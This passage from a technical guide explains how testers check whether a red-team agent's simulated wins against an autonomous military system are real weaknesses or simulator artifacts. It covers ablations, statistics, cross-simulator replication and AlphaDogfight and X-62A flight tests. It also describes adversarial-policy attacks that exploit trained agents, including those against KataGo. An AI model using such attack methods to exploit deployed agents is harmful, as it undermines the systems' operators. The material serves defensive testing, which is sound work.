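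Faults also rarely crash the software. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used physical laws to test four physics engines, including ones from Google and NVIDIA. In about 20 days, it found 5,932 starting conditions that led to wrong results, but only a little over 20 that caused a crash. One check required that two different starting states never end in the same final state, which holds only without friction or chaotic motion. Most ground vehicles need friction to move, so this check would be of little use for the convoy.

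A breach in a winning run may not have caused the win, so testers should count breaches in defeats as well. On the five tasks where the robot's objects flew out most often, these ejections occurred in 40 of one policy's 44 failures but in only 19 of its 216 successes, so they were clearly linked to failure. Yet when Zhou and colleagues replayed those runs with the ejection suppressed, only 21 of the 40 failures turned into successes, and 10 of the 19 successes turned into failures. Sometimes the ejection had helped the robot, because an ejected can happened to land back in the basket.

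### Find the decisive moment

In a battle of several hundred steps, most of red's actions don't affect the result. Testers can find the part that matters by replaying the battle up to a chosen time, then letting both sides continue with fresh random numbers. If they do this 50 times from each of 20 points, the 1,000 partial runs show how red's chance of winning changed during the battle. As an invented example, suppose that chance is 30% at 60 s, 35% at 90 s and 85% at 95 s. The testers can then study the five seconds between 90 s and 95 s instead of several minutes of battle.

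Software can also search for the important steps. *RICE* (2024) describes a method called StateMask, which trains a second network to replace as many of an agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing its final reward. The result depends on the steps that the network cannot replace. This identifies when red's actions mattered, but the tester still has to work out why.

Blue's records of the same seconds are just as important. Blue may have failed to detect red, mistaken it for a civilian car, or identified it correctly and chosen a bad response. A tester who sees only that blue stopped can't tell which of these happened. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes among its test methods "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording how an autonomous system perceives and decides.

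The cause of a win can come well before the odds change. If red reached the perfect firing position at 40 s because it knew where blue would go, the jump in the odds at 95 s shows only when that knowledge took effect.

### Reduce the scenario

Next, the tester removes parts of the scenario and checks whether red still wins. In the valley scenario, the tester can remove the trucks, the second red vehicle, the weather and most of the buildings, ideally taking out half of what remains each time. Because red does not win every run, each reduced version needs several dozen runs. The tester also has to confirm that the decisive moment is still the same, since red may win the smaller battle by another method.

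Zhou and colleagues removed the robot from the simulation, placed the can in the basket at 300 slightly different positions, and let the simulation run. The can still flew out in 91% of cases, so the robot's movements could not be the cause. They then ran the collision-detection code alone on recorded positions of the can and basket. In all 20 cases they traced, the code reported an overlap between two objects that were not touching. A fixed threshold had made it mishandle very small triangles in the basket's thin wall. With the smaller threshold from a later release, all 20 false contacts disappeared.

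A reduced scenario is also easier to hand over to the simulator's developers, who are more likely to repair a fault they can reproduce with one vehicle and one wall than one they have to find in a full battle. If the cause is in blue instead, the reduced scenario helps blue's developers in the same way.

### Change one factor at a time

An ablation removes or degrades one factor while everything else stays the same. If red keeps winning, the win probably did not depend on that factor. If red starts losing, the factor may have been essential, but there are usually other explanations.

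| Change | What it tests | Another reason why red may win less |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tracks instead of true state | Whether red needs data that its sensors could not supply | The policy has never seen such input |
| Added delay | Whether red needs reactions faster than a real crew or radio link allows | Red learned its timing without the delay |
| Shorter time step | Whether red exploits what the simulator skips between updates | Hit chances defined per step now apply more often |
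| Coarser control | Whether red needs steering or aim more precise than a real machine's | Red never learned to correct for the rounding |
| Altered scoring | Whether the win counts under a better definition | The new definition excludes some genuine wins |
| Different version of blue | Whether the weakness is specific to one version | The new version is stronger overall |

When programmers shorten the time step, they have to convert every per-step probability, and red and blue should still make decisions as often as before. Even then, testers can't compare two battles move by move. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran two simulations of a double pendulum that initially differed by about 2 parts in 10 quadrillion, a difference the size of a rounding error. The gap grew tenfold every 32 steps, so it was large within about 500. Battles can be sensitive in the same way, so testers should compare win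 rates over many runs.

Any disturbance may break a win that depends on exact timing, so a tester also needs to know what an irrelevant change does. When Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which the physics engine pushes overlapping objects apart, 18 of 21 failed can placements succeeded on replay. But 14 of the 21 also succeeded when the can was made ten times heavier, and 12 did when the engine was given more rounds of calculation. The success counts alone were therefore weak evidence of what had caused the failures. The can's peak speed was more informative. It was typically 1.4 m/s with the limit, 3.7 m/s with the heavier can, and 11.2 m/s with more calculation. As a further control, the team applied the limit to 133 runs in which the engine had not ejected an object, and no outcome changed.

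An ablation can also change the task. In those replays, the limit took effect only 0.1 s before the ejection, but when the team kept it on throughout new runs, success on a different basket task fell from 90% to 50%. When the team repaired the threshold instead, the robot succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs across the five tasks, compared with 89 before the repair.

To see how a change in scoring affects the results, testers can often rescore stored runs without new simulations. They should first test the scoring code on cases with known answers. *RoMA* (2026), a system that generates training environments for robots, required each success check to reject the starting position, accept a correctly completed task and reject deliberate near misses. This test exposed problems that led to revisions in 20.1% of the environments. A check that the convoy has been "stopped" should likewise reject a battle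 in which the trucks merely pause at a junction. Changing the reward is a different experiment because it has no effect on red until red trains again.

Changing how blue plays can affect red's win rate differently depending on how red was trained. Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, trained red teams at the US Naval Postgraduate School against a fixed blue team, then made 25% or 75% of blue's moves random and ran 100 battles for each red team. Red won 22%, 30% or 41% of these battles on average, depending on the learning algorithm. Increasing the share of random moves clearly lowered red's win rate with only one of the three algorithms. A tester who tried a single red agent could draw the wrong conclusion about blue.

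Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when another factor has the same effect. If red receives the convoy's true position both directly and through a "nearest enemy" field, removing only one may not change the outcome. Testers who suspect this should remove both together.

### What retraining adds

In the valley ambush, leaked data gave red the convoy's true position. Suppose red waits behind a barn and the testers run 200 battles under each condition, with these invented results.

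| Condition | Red wins |
|---|---|
| Original simulation | 80% |
| Shorter time step | 79% |
| Added delay | 78% |
| Sensor tracks, same policy | 35% |
| Sensor tracks, retrained policy | 60% |

The first three results suggest that red is not exploiting gaps between updates or reacting impossibly fast. With 200 runs per condition, the margin of error on each difference is about 8 percentage points, so a small effect is still possible. The testers also learn little from adding a 1 s delay if a real crew needs 15 s.

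The fall to 35% is, by itself, weak evidence that red needed the leak. Red trained on exact positions at every step, but now it receives estimates that jump every 10 s, arrive late and sometimes disappear. A policy can fail on unfamiliar input even when that input contains everything it needs.

Trained military agents can be very sensitive to small changes in their input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained a commander for the *StarCraft II* version of the TigerClaw battle, then slightly altered what it observed. Its performance dropped sharply, although the battle was the same. They chose the changes to do as much harm as possible, so ordinary sensor errors would usually do less. Testers can easily check for this fragility by shifting every true position by 5 m, which should make no tactical difference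 in the valley. If red's win rate collapses, its policy is fragile and the 35% is even weaker evidence about the leak.

Retraining gives red a chance to learn from sensor tracks. Its 60% win rate shows that it did not need exact positions to beat this blue system in this simulator. Retraining recovered 25 of the 45 points that red had lost. The other 20 are a rough estimate of how much the leak added to red's win rate, and probably an overestimate, because further training on tracks might raise red's win rate above 60%. For a fair comparison, the testers should also give the original red the same amount of extra training on true positions.

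They then have to watch how the retrained red wins. If it still waits behind the barn but fires a little later, the original tactic works without the leak. If it has found a different attack, the 60% isn't evidence about the barn tactic. Continuing from the old policy's weights is a good test of whether the old tactic can still work, while training from scratch better shows what other attacks red could find.

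A low win rate after retraining would have been harder to interpret. If red had won only 5% of the time, the tactic might have needed exact positions, or the training might have failed. Testers would have needed to retrain red several more times, sometimes for longer, before concluding that its original wins depended on the leak.

Successful training is no evidence that the simulator is correct. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave a learning agent hints calculated from a pendulum model whose mass was wrong by 100%. The agent learned about as well as it did with hints from the correct model.

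### How many runs to make

To compare two win rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed per condition is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 80% to 50%, p̄ is 0.65. The two terms in the brackets are 1.32 and 0.54, their sum squared is 3.46, and dividing by 0.3² gives 38.4, or 39 runs per condition.

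Detecting a small effect takes far more runs, about 1,100 per condition for a fall from 80% to 75%. A tester who makes 39 runs and sees no significant change has ruled out a large effect but not a moderate one.

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If six ablations have no real effect and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.83% level, and the 39 runs needed become 60. Ballard used a related correction, Tukey's test, to compare the three learning algorithms, and only the difference between the best and the worst remained significant.

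These formulas assume independent runs. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that cutting one long simulation into 32 blocks and treating them as separate runs produced too many false alarms. Retraining raises a similar problem. A thousand battles with one retrained policy give a precise win rate for that policy, but retraining with a different random seed might produce a policy that wins 45% or 70% of its battles. Testers who want to know what retraining achieves should train several policies and report each one's win rate.

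### Strange wins that exposed real flaws

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that a bizarre opponent can reveal a real weakness. The team used two-player games between simulated robots. The "victims" were policies that other researchers had trained through self-play for at least 680 million steps. The team froze each victim, as a tester would freeze a finished blue system, and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary had no access to the victim's weights and was rewarded only for winning.

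In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a line. A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of games, while an adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversary won, the team replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position and left the adversary unchanged. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, up from 47% without the mask, as one would expect of a runner that can't see its opponent. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by blocking it or exploiting the physics engine.

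This result is more convincing than the fall to 35% in the valley, because unfamiliar input can make a policy worse but is unlikely to make it much better.

To test whether any odd opponent would have confused the victims, Gleave and colleagues also tried one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games against the runner and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out game. So in most cases the adversary's wins depended on something more specific than unfamiliar behaviour.

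Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first originally had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, exploiting a weakness that the retraining hadn't fixed.

Later work found the same pattern in Go, where the program plays under the same rules in a test as in a real match, so a simulator fault can't explain the adversary's wins. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a trained adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. One of the researchers on *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) learned to win with the attack by hand. KataGo's developer then added such attacks to the program's training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially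 robust?* (2024), a new adversary still won 65% of games against one retrained version, and another won 56% against a later version that searched 16 times as many positions per move.

Changing the number of attackers can also defeat a repair. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences collapse when attackers retrain and their number changes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a program that looks for remaining weaknesses by searching for situations in which a policy fails. It needs less computation because it doesn't train an adversary.

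Testers should therefore not dismiss a win because red's behaviour looks absurd. If blue's driverless vehicle stops whenever a red vehicle reverses towards it, a tester can repeat the masking test by feeding blue a fixed, ordinary track of that red vehicle during the decisive seconds. If blue then drives on and survives, the flaw is in how blue responds to what it sees, and repairing the simulator's terrain will not remove it.

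## Repeating the win in other simulators and in live tests

A masking test can show that blue reacts badly to what it sees, but the test runs in the same simulator as the original win. If that simulator draws red's vehicle in a way no real camera would show it, blue may be stopping for something it will never see on a road. Testers can learn more by repeating the win in a simulator that other people built and then, where possible, with real vehicles.

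### Carrying a strategy into a second simulator

A second simulator helps only if its faults differ from the first one's, as with averaging over simulators in training. Products from different companies may share a terrain database, so testers should find out where each component came from before they start.

They then match the scenario by converting positions and units, placing the same buildings and installing the same version of blue's software. They should also compare simple behaviour unrelated to red's tactic, such as a vehicle's braking distance or the range at which blue's lidar detects a parked truck. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, made such a check on three lane-keeping programs. Each program drove 16 roads ten times in each of three simulators. No car left its lane, and the cars' deviation from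 the centre of the lane varied by less than 0.7 m.

If testers keep adjusting the second simulator until red wins there as well, they may copy the first simulator's fault into it. It is safer to match only what the specification or a measurement supports.

The next stage is to replay red's recorded actions while blue's software responds freely. If the second simulator stops red at the ridge, and testers confirm that the real ridge is solid, they know the original win relied on a simulator error. Most other failures are weak evidence against the win, because small differences in handling add up. If red's heading differs by 1°, red is 16 m off course after 900 m, perhaps in front of the barn instead of behind it. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying a plan instead of steering commands: drive to the barn, wait until the lead vehicle has passed, then fire at the first truck.

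After that, red's policy chooses its own actions from what it observes in the second simulator, so it can correct its course. A win here is much stronger evidence than a successful replay, but a loss may only mean that the input is unfamiliar. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco had this problem with TCP, a driving program trained in the simulator CARLA. The existing version failed consistently in all three of their simulators, so they had to retrain it on data from all three before they could test it. To check for this problem, testers can give red an easy task, such as driving to the bridge with no convoy present. If red can't do that, its loss is not evidence about the ambush.

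The last stage is to retrain red from scratch in the second simulator. If it learns the same ambush, the weakness is probably not specific to the first simulator. But red may also learn to exploit the second simulator's faults, so testers have to check how it wins. If it has found a new tactic, they can test that tactic in the first simulator.

| Stage | If red still wins | If red loses |
|---|---|---|
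| Replay the actions | Both simulators allow the movements | Red tried something the second simulator forbids, or small differences added up |
| Run the policy | The tactic survives different physics and sensor models | The tactic needs the first simulator, or the policy can't handle the new input |
| Retrain | Both simulators contain the weakness, provided the tactic is the same | The tactic needs the first simulator, the training failed, or the second simulator has its own fault |

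If red loses at every stage, the testers know that the simulators disagree but not which one is right. They can trace the disagreement by swapping one component at a time. If the ambush starts to work in the second simulator once they load the first simulator's terrain, the two terrain models must differ in something that matters, perhaps the height of a hedge, which somebody can measure at the farm.

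### How often driving simulators disagree

Most of the published figures on disagreement come from tests of self-driving cars, where a failure of the car corresponds to a win for red.

A result may not repeat even in the simulator that produced it. Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied such "flaky" tests in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites their finding that rerunning a test can turn a pass into a failure, and lists possible causes, including the timing of messages between programs and competition for the graphics processor.

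Estimates of how many simulated driving tests are flaky, meaning that identical runs can give different results, vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) says that a third of the CARLA scenarios in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% in a different setup. Testers therefore have to measure the rate in their own simulator before they conclude that a win failed to repeat because they switched to a second one.

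Small numerical differences can also change the outcome for air-combat agents. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, ran identical neural networks on different types of graphics processor. The outputs differed by about a millionth, but the agent issued 50 commands a second, and the differences sometimes grew until they turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two.

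Two simulators can also give different outcomes for the same scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 traffic scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, detailed one. The outcomes matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another.

These percentages make the simulators look more alike than they are, because they agreed mostly on scenarios in which the car drove safely. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Since the simulators disagreed on at least 21.5%, the car failed in both in at most 1.7/(1.7 + 21.5), or about 7%, of the scenarios in which it failed in either. A tester who wants to know whether red's wins will repeat should use this figure rather than the overall agreement.

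Most of the disagreements were failures that occurred only in the detailed simulator. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for one system and 16% for the other. Rerunning a win from a detailed simulator in a simple one is therefore a poor test, because the simple one may leave out whatever made blue fail.

Searching for failures only in the fast simulator also worked badly. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches of about 600 tests each found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. *SimFusion* instead predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario and uses the detailed one unless agreement looks likely. With the same computing time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. But it found only 17% to 22% more failures than a version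 that chose between the simulators at random, so most of the gain seems to come from mixing the two simulators, though the team credits the predictor.

Testers can also combine simulators of similar detail. In their ensemble study, Sorokin and colleagues searched for roads on which a program left its lane in two simulators at once, then checked the failures in a third. On average, 70% repeated there. When the search used a single simulator, only 47% of failures repeated, but they had to do so in both of the other simulators. If the two checks were independent, a 47% rate for both would mean √0.47, or 69%, for each, close to the 70% from the joint search. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the joint search finds better failures, though it does show that a failure already seen in two simulators is more likely to repeat in the third than a failure seen in only one is to repeat in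 both of the others.

The averages also hide large differences between driving programs. Failures that the team found with one pair of simulators repeated in the third simulator 99% of the time for one program and 25% of the time for another, so a repeat rate measured with one blue system may be badly wrong for a different one.

The team counted a failure as repeated only if it happened in all five reruns. That rule would be too strict for most of red's tactics, so testers should compare win rates instead. A real ambush that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of winning five times in a row, so the rule would discard about two out of three such ambushes.

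In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested how well two general-purpose simulators, which they called "digital siblings", predict failures in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of a particular car, here a 1:16 scale model. They generated roads in each sibling, ran them in the other as well, and multiplied the two failure probabilities. For one driving program, the siblings' failure probabilities had correlations of 0.65 and 0.58 with the twin's, and the product had a correlation of 0.71. The product had the highest correlation in four of six comparisons, but in one it did worse than either sibling alone. Since the twin is also a simulator, the results don't show how many of the failures would happen to the physical car.

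Two of the three simulators in the ensemble study, Udacity and Donkey, run on the same game engine, Unity, so they are not fully independent. The studies aren't fully independent either, since Andrea Stocco is an author of all three that combine simulators. Stocco is also an author of a white paper, *Software-Defined Defence* by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), which calls for testing civilian methods of this kind under adversarial and contested conditions before armed forces rely on them. None of the cars in these studies faced an opponent that had trained to exploit the simulator.

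### How much a repeated win is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that red has found 1,000 winning strategies. Half exploit genuine weaknesses in blue, and half exploit simulator artifacts. Genuine wins repeat in a second simulator 80% of the time. Artifact wins repeat 10% of the time if the two simulators are independent, but 60% of the time if they share a lot of code.

| | Independent simulators | Shared code |
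|---|---|---|
| Genuine wins that repeat | 400 | 400 |
| Artifacts that repeat | 50 | 300 |
| Share of repeated wins that are genuine | 89% | 57% |
| Share of unrepeated wins that are genuine | 18% | 33% |

The third row is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(genuine | repeated) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

With shared code, 0.6 replaces 0.1, and the probability that a repeated win is genuine is 0.57, only slightly more than the 50% the testers assumed before they opened the second simulator. A failure to repeat isn't conclusive either. Even with independent simulators, 100 of the 550 wins that fail to repeat are genuine, and a tester who discards all 550 leaves blue with the weaknesses those 100 exposed.

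A third independent simulator would raise the 89% to 98%. But if it has exactly the same faults as the second, every artifact that passed the second will also pass the third, and the figure stays at 89%.

The result also depends on how many wins in the first simulator were genuine. If that simulator has so many faults that only 10% of the wins were genuine, a repeated win has only a 47% chance of being genuine, even with independent simulators.

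Testers can estimate how often artifacts repeat by running ones they have already diagnosed in the second simulator. If 2 of 20 repeat, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%, which puts the 89% anywhere from 73% to 97%. The driving studies can't be used to estimate these rates, because nobody knew independently which failures were genuine. In the ensemble study, a failure counted as valid if it repeated.

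### Choosing what to test live

A live test removes the simulator's errors only from the parts of the battle that are staged for real. Testers seldom need to stage the whole battle, because most of the doubt is usually about one step in the win. In the valley, the main doubt is whether blue's sensors would miss a vehicle parked behind the farm. The testers can check this by parking a similar vehicle there and driving the real blue vehicle past it, without firing a missile.

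If blue misses the parked vehicle on 14 of 20 passes (an invented result), the best estimate of the miss rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. That establishes that the blind spot exists, but 20 passes are too few to check a simulator that predicts a miss rate of 75%, because the true rate might be 50%.

DARPA's work on AI fighter pilots is an example of this piecemeal testing. It began with a well-known win in simulation, and live flights have since tested some of the assumptions behind that win.

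### AlphaDogfight, a win with many explanations

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a DARPA competition for AI agents that fly simulated F-16s in close-range combat. On 20 August 2020 the winner, Heron Systems' Falco, beat an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Falco had trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The same questions apply to Falco's wins as to red's, although the match did not test an autonomous blue system.

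The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source flight model. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues at APL attribute Falco's success to accurate gun attacks from the front, which scored quick kills as the two aircraft met. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the AI and none by the pilot.

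The simulator did not actually contain a gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Aviation Week describes a one-degree cone 3,000 ft long. Pope and colleagues, whose agent for Lockheed Martin came second, give the cone an aperture of 2°, which matches if the one degree is measured on each side of the nose. The cone began at 500 ft, and the damage per second at a distance of d feet was

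(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

so an aircraft did damage five times as fast at 500 ft as at 2,500 ft.

With a real gun, a pilot has to decide when to fire and aim ahead of the target. If shells average, say, 3,000 ft/s, they take half a second to travel 1,500 ft, and an aircraft crossing at 600 ft/s moves 300 ft in that time. In a head-on attack the target moves mostly along the line of fire, so leaving out the need to aim ahead matters less for Falco's preferred shot than for one from the side. But the Navy commander says a head-on pass leaves only about three seconds to aim and shoot, and calls it a low-probability shot. The cone therefore probably made Falco's attacks look more effective than they would be with a real gun, though nobody has published by how much.

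Falco also had information that no real fighter has. At every step, the simulator gave agents the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues themselves call such perfect state information unrealistic. APL tried to even this out for Banger, whose virtual-reality headset showed information "intended to match" the agent's, including the opponent's distance, closing speed and health. This narrowed the gap, but Banger still had to read a display, while Falco received exact numbers. Both were also much better informed than the crew of a real aircraft.

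Some of Falco's behaviour broke only the rules of peacetime training. Air Force pilots in training must stay at least 500 ft apart and may not take gun shots at angles above 135°, which rules out head-on attacks. The simulator did not enforce these limits, and DARPA's programme manager said both aircraft broke them routinely. An enemy would have no reason to respect them in war. Banger said the rules build habits and that an AI could exploit a pilot's reluctance to fly so close. That would be a real weakness of human pilots, although an enemy who flew this way would also risk a collision.

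Falco sent only about 10 commands a second, although the simulator accepted 50, so fast control explains less of its success than that limit suggests. Heron's lead developer said many rivals seemed to use all 50 and attributed Falco's accurate aim to its smoother flying. A real AI-piloted aircraft could keep the advantage of flying smoothly.

| Feature of the match | What kind of advantage | Would it survive in war? |
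|---|---|---|
| Damage cone instead of a gun | Simulator artifact | No, though head-on shots depend on it less than crossing shots |
| Exact data on the opponent | Information advantage | Not fully; it depends on the sensors |
| Passes closer than 500 ft | Breach of training rules | Yes, at the risk of a collision |
| Head-on gun attacks | Breach of training rules, with help from the cone | Yes, but probably with fewer hits |
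| Smooth, precise control | Ability of the agent | Probably |
| No g-forces on the pilot | Simulator artifact that helped the human | No |

The last row shows that artifacts can favour either side. In the final fight, the two aircraft circled at low altitude at 9 g, a load that would have exhausted Banger in a real cockpit.

Lockheed Martin's agent also beat an F-16 instructor-course graduate 5–0. This shows that Heron's result was not a fluke of one training run, but it is no evidence that either agent could have won without the artifacts, because both used the same simulator, with the same cone and the same error-free data. No account of the trials describes a rematch with a modelled gun or noisy sensor tracks, which could have shown how much each advantage contributed to the score.

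### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. A safety pilot on board can switch off the AI. The aircraft's flights since 2022 did not repeat Falco's wins, because they used different agents and tasks, but each campaign replaced some part of the simulation with something real.

Agents from four developers first flew a real F-16 in December 2022 as part of Air Combat Evolution, the programme that followed AlphaDogfight. They fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Aviationist counts 12 flights, including long-range fights for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The flights tested whether an agent developed in a simulator can control a real aircraft, but they did not test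 AlphaDogfight's assumptions about sensors and guns. DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

In 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights, which began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The F-16's pilot felt g-forces and could surprise the agent in ways that a simulated opponent might not. Kohler doesn't report wins or losses, or explain how the agent knew where the F-16 was.

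In the live flights, the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 ft, so they never reached the distances at which Falco's head-on attacks would have done most of their damage. At a constant closing speed, the damage from AlphaDogfight's cone in a head-on pass is proportional to (3,000 − d)², where d is the distance in feet at which the attacker turns away. Turning away at 2,000 ft instead of 500 ft therefore leaves (1,000/2,500)², or 16%, of the damage.

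The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the campaign. Changes between flights are normal in development, but they make a later success weaker evidence about the version that came out of the simulator.

HAVE REMY, a military test that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, moved a missile-evading agent through increasingly realistic stages. Lockheed says the agent trained on billions of missions in its fast simulation engine, then flew in a detailed F-16 simulator and finally in the X-62A aircraft. The company claims that more than 100 test points (individual planned trials) demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". It has not published how often the agent would have escaped, or how many agents worked in the fast simulator but failed in the detailed one.

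The Aviationist doesn't explain how the tests represented the missile. It was presumably simulated, since the aircraft carried pilots. If so, the flights checked whether the real aircraft could perform the agent's manoeuvres, but any error in the simulator's missile model would have carried over to the flight tests. HAVE REMY did not test AlphaDogfight's gun or its close-range fights. Engineers also used flight results to refine the AI within hours, so the flights served partly as training.

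HAVE HEAT came closest to testing AlphaDogfight's assumption of perfect information. In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor pod on the X-62A to intercept another aircraft, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights and says the tests replaced simulated target data with real sensor data.

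The company doesn't say how many attempts failed. Even if none did and the attempts were independent, 27 successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. Attempts within one flight share the same weather, sensor and target, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is also unclear from either account whether the T-38 tried to escape. An agent that can find and approach a cooperative target may still lose track of one that turns hard at close range, where Falco benefited most from exact data.

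A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested software that keeps the aircraft within limits set by its users. AlphaDogfight had no such software to enforce training distances. Kohler reports that the next upgrade will add a radar.

| Flights | AlphaDogfight assumptions tested | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | An agent can fly a real F-16 as it flew a simulated one | Real opponent, real sensors, gun |
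| 2023 | An agent can fight a human in a real aircraft | Gun, passes closer than 2,000 ft; source of target data not stated |
| HAVE REMY | An agent's hard manoeuvres work in a real aircraft | Real opponent, target sensing, gun |
| HAVE HEAT | An agent can work from real sensor data | Close-range dogfight, gun |

None of these flights tested the damage cone against a real or realistically modelled gun, and none is reported to have combined live sensor data with a close-range dogfight. Falco's attack needed both accurate aim and precise knowledge of a fast-moving opponent. Testing aim and sensing separately can't show whether they would work together, because a sensor error small enough to be harmless during an intercept could spoil a shot that has to stay within 35 ft of its target at 2,000 ft.

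## Judging whether a real adversary could and would use the strategy

Even if a tactic wins again in a second simulator or a partial live test, a real enemy's crews may not be able to carry it out with their own equipment. An enemy that could use the tactic may still prefer something else. Testers should first check whether the enemy could carry out the tactic, because its motives don't matter if it can't.

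### Checking the strategy step by step

Testers first write the win down as a sequence of steps that a crew could follow. For each step, they ask what the crew must see, how fast it must act, whom it must coordinate with, what equipment and training it needs, and what it is likely to lose. They then compare the answers with the written specification of the opponent. The next table applies this method to the farm ambush, using invented figures.

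| Step | What it takes | What the enemy has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the farm before the convoy | A 4-minute drive | 10 minutes' warning from the radar | Feasible |
| Choose this bend | A reason to expect that blue sees poorly here | The road and departure times, but not blue's software | Unknown |
| Hit three moving trucks | A first shot within 15 s | At least 15 s from a new track to a shot | Barely feasible |
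| Share out the targets | Contact between the two vehicles | Radio, since both are on the same side of the ridge | Feasible |
| Accept the losses | Both vehicles, every time | Willingness to lose one | Doubtful |

The third step needs some arithmetic. Suppose a crew at the farm can see 400 m of road. At 10 m/s, each truck is in view for 40 s. The trucks drive 50 m apart, so the third comes into view 10 s after the first appears and disappears 40 s later, at 50 s. Each red vehicle needs 12 s between shots, and a missile destroys its target 80% of the time.

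In the simulator, red fires its first missile after 2 s and has time to fire all four, which gives a single vehicle an 82% chance of destroying all three trucks. A crew that needs 15 s can fire only three missiles, at 15, 27 and 39 s, because the fourth would come a second too late. All three have to hit, and the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%. A crew that needs 30 s gets only two shots, so it can't destroy three trucks without help from the second vehicle. A well-drilled crew could therefore use the tactic, but it would be much less useful to a slow one.

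The second step is harder to judge because red learned about the bend by fighting blue's software many thousands of times. Testers can find out whether an enemy would need that experience by giving a map to ten officers who know nothing about blue's software and asking each to mark the best place for an ambush. If six mark the farm, ordinary tactical sense is enough. If nobody does, the enemy would have to discover the blind spot by capturing a vehicle or watching many convoys.

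A strategy can also be unreliable even when every step is feasible. If five independent steps each work 90% of the time, all five work only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A simulator that lets every step succeed will overstate red's win rate.

A failed step doesn't rule out a strategy if the enemy has a substitute, such as a good radar in place of Falco's exact data or a scout drone in place of the leaked position. Testers can add the substitute to the simulator, with its own errors and delays, and see whether red still wins.

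### Having people carry it out

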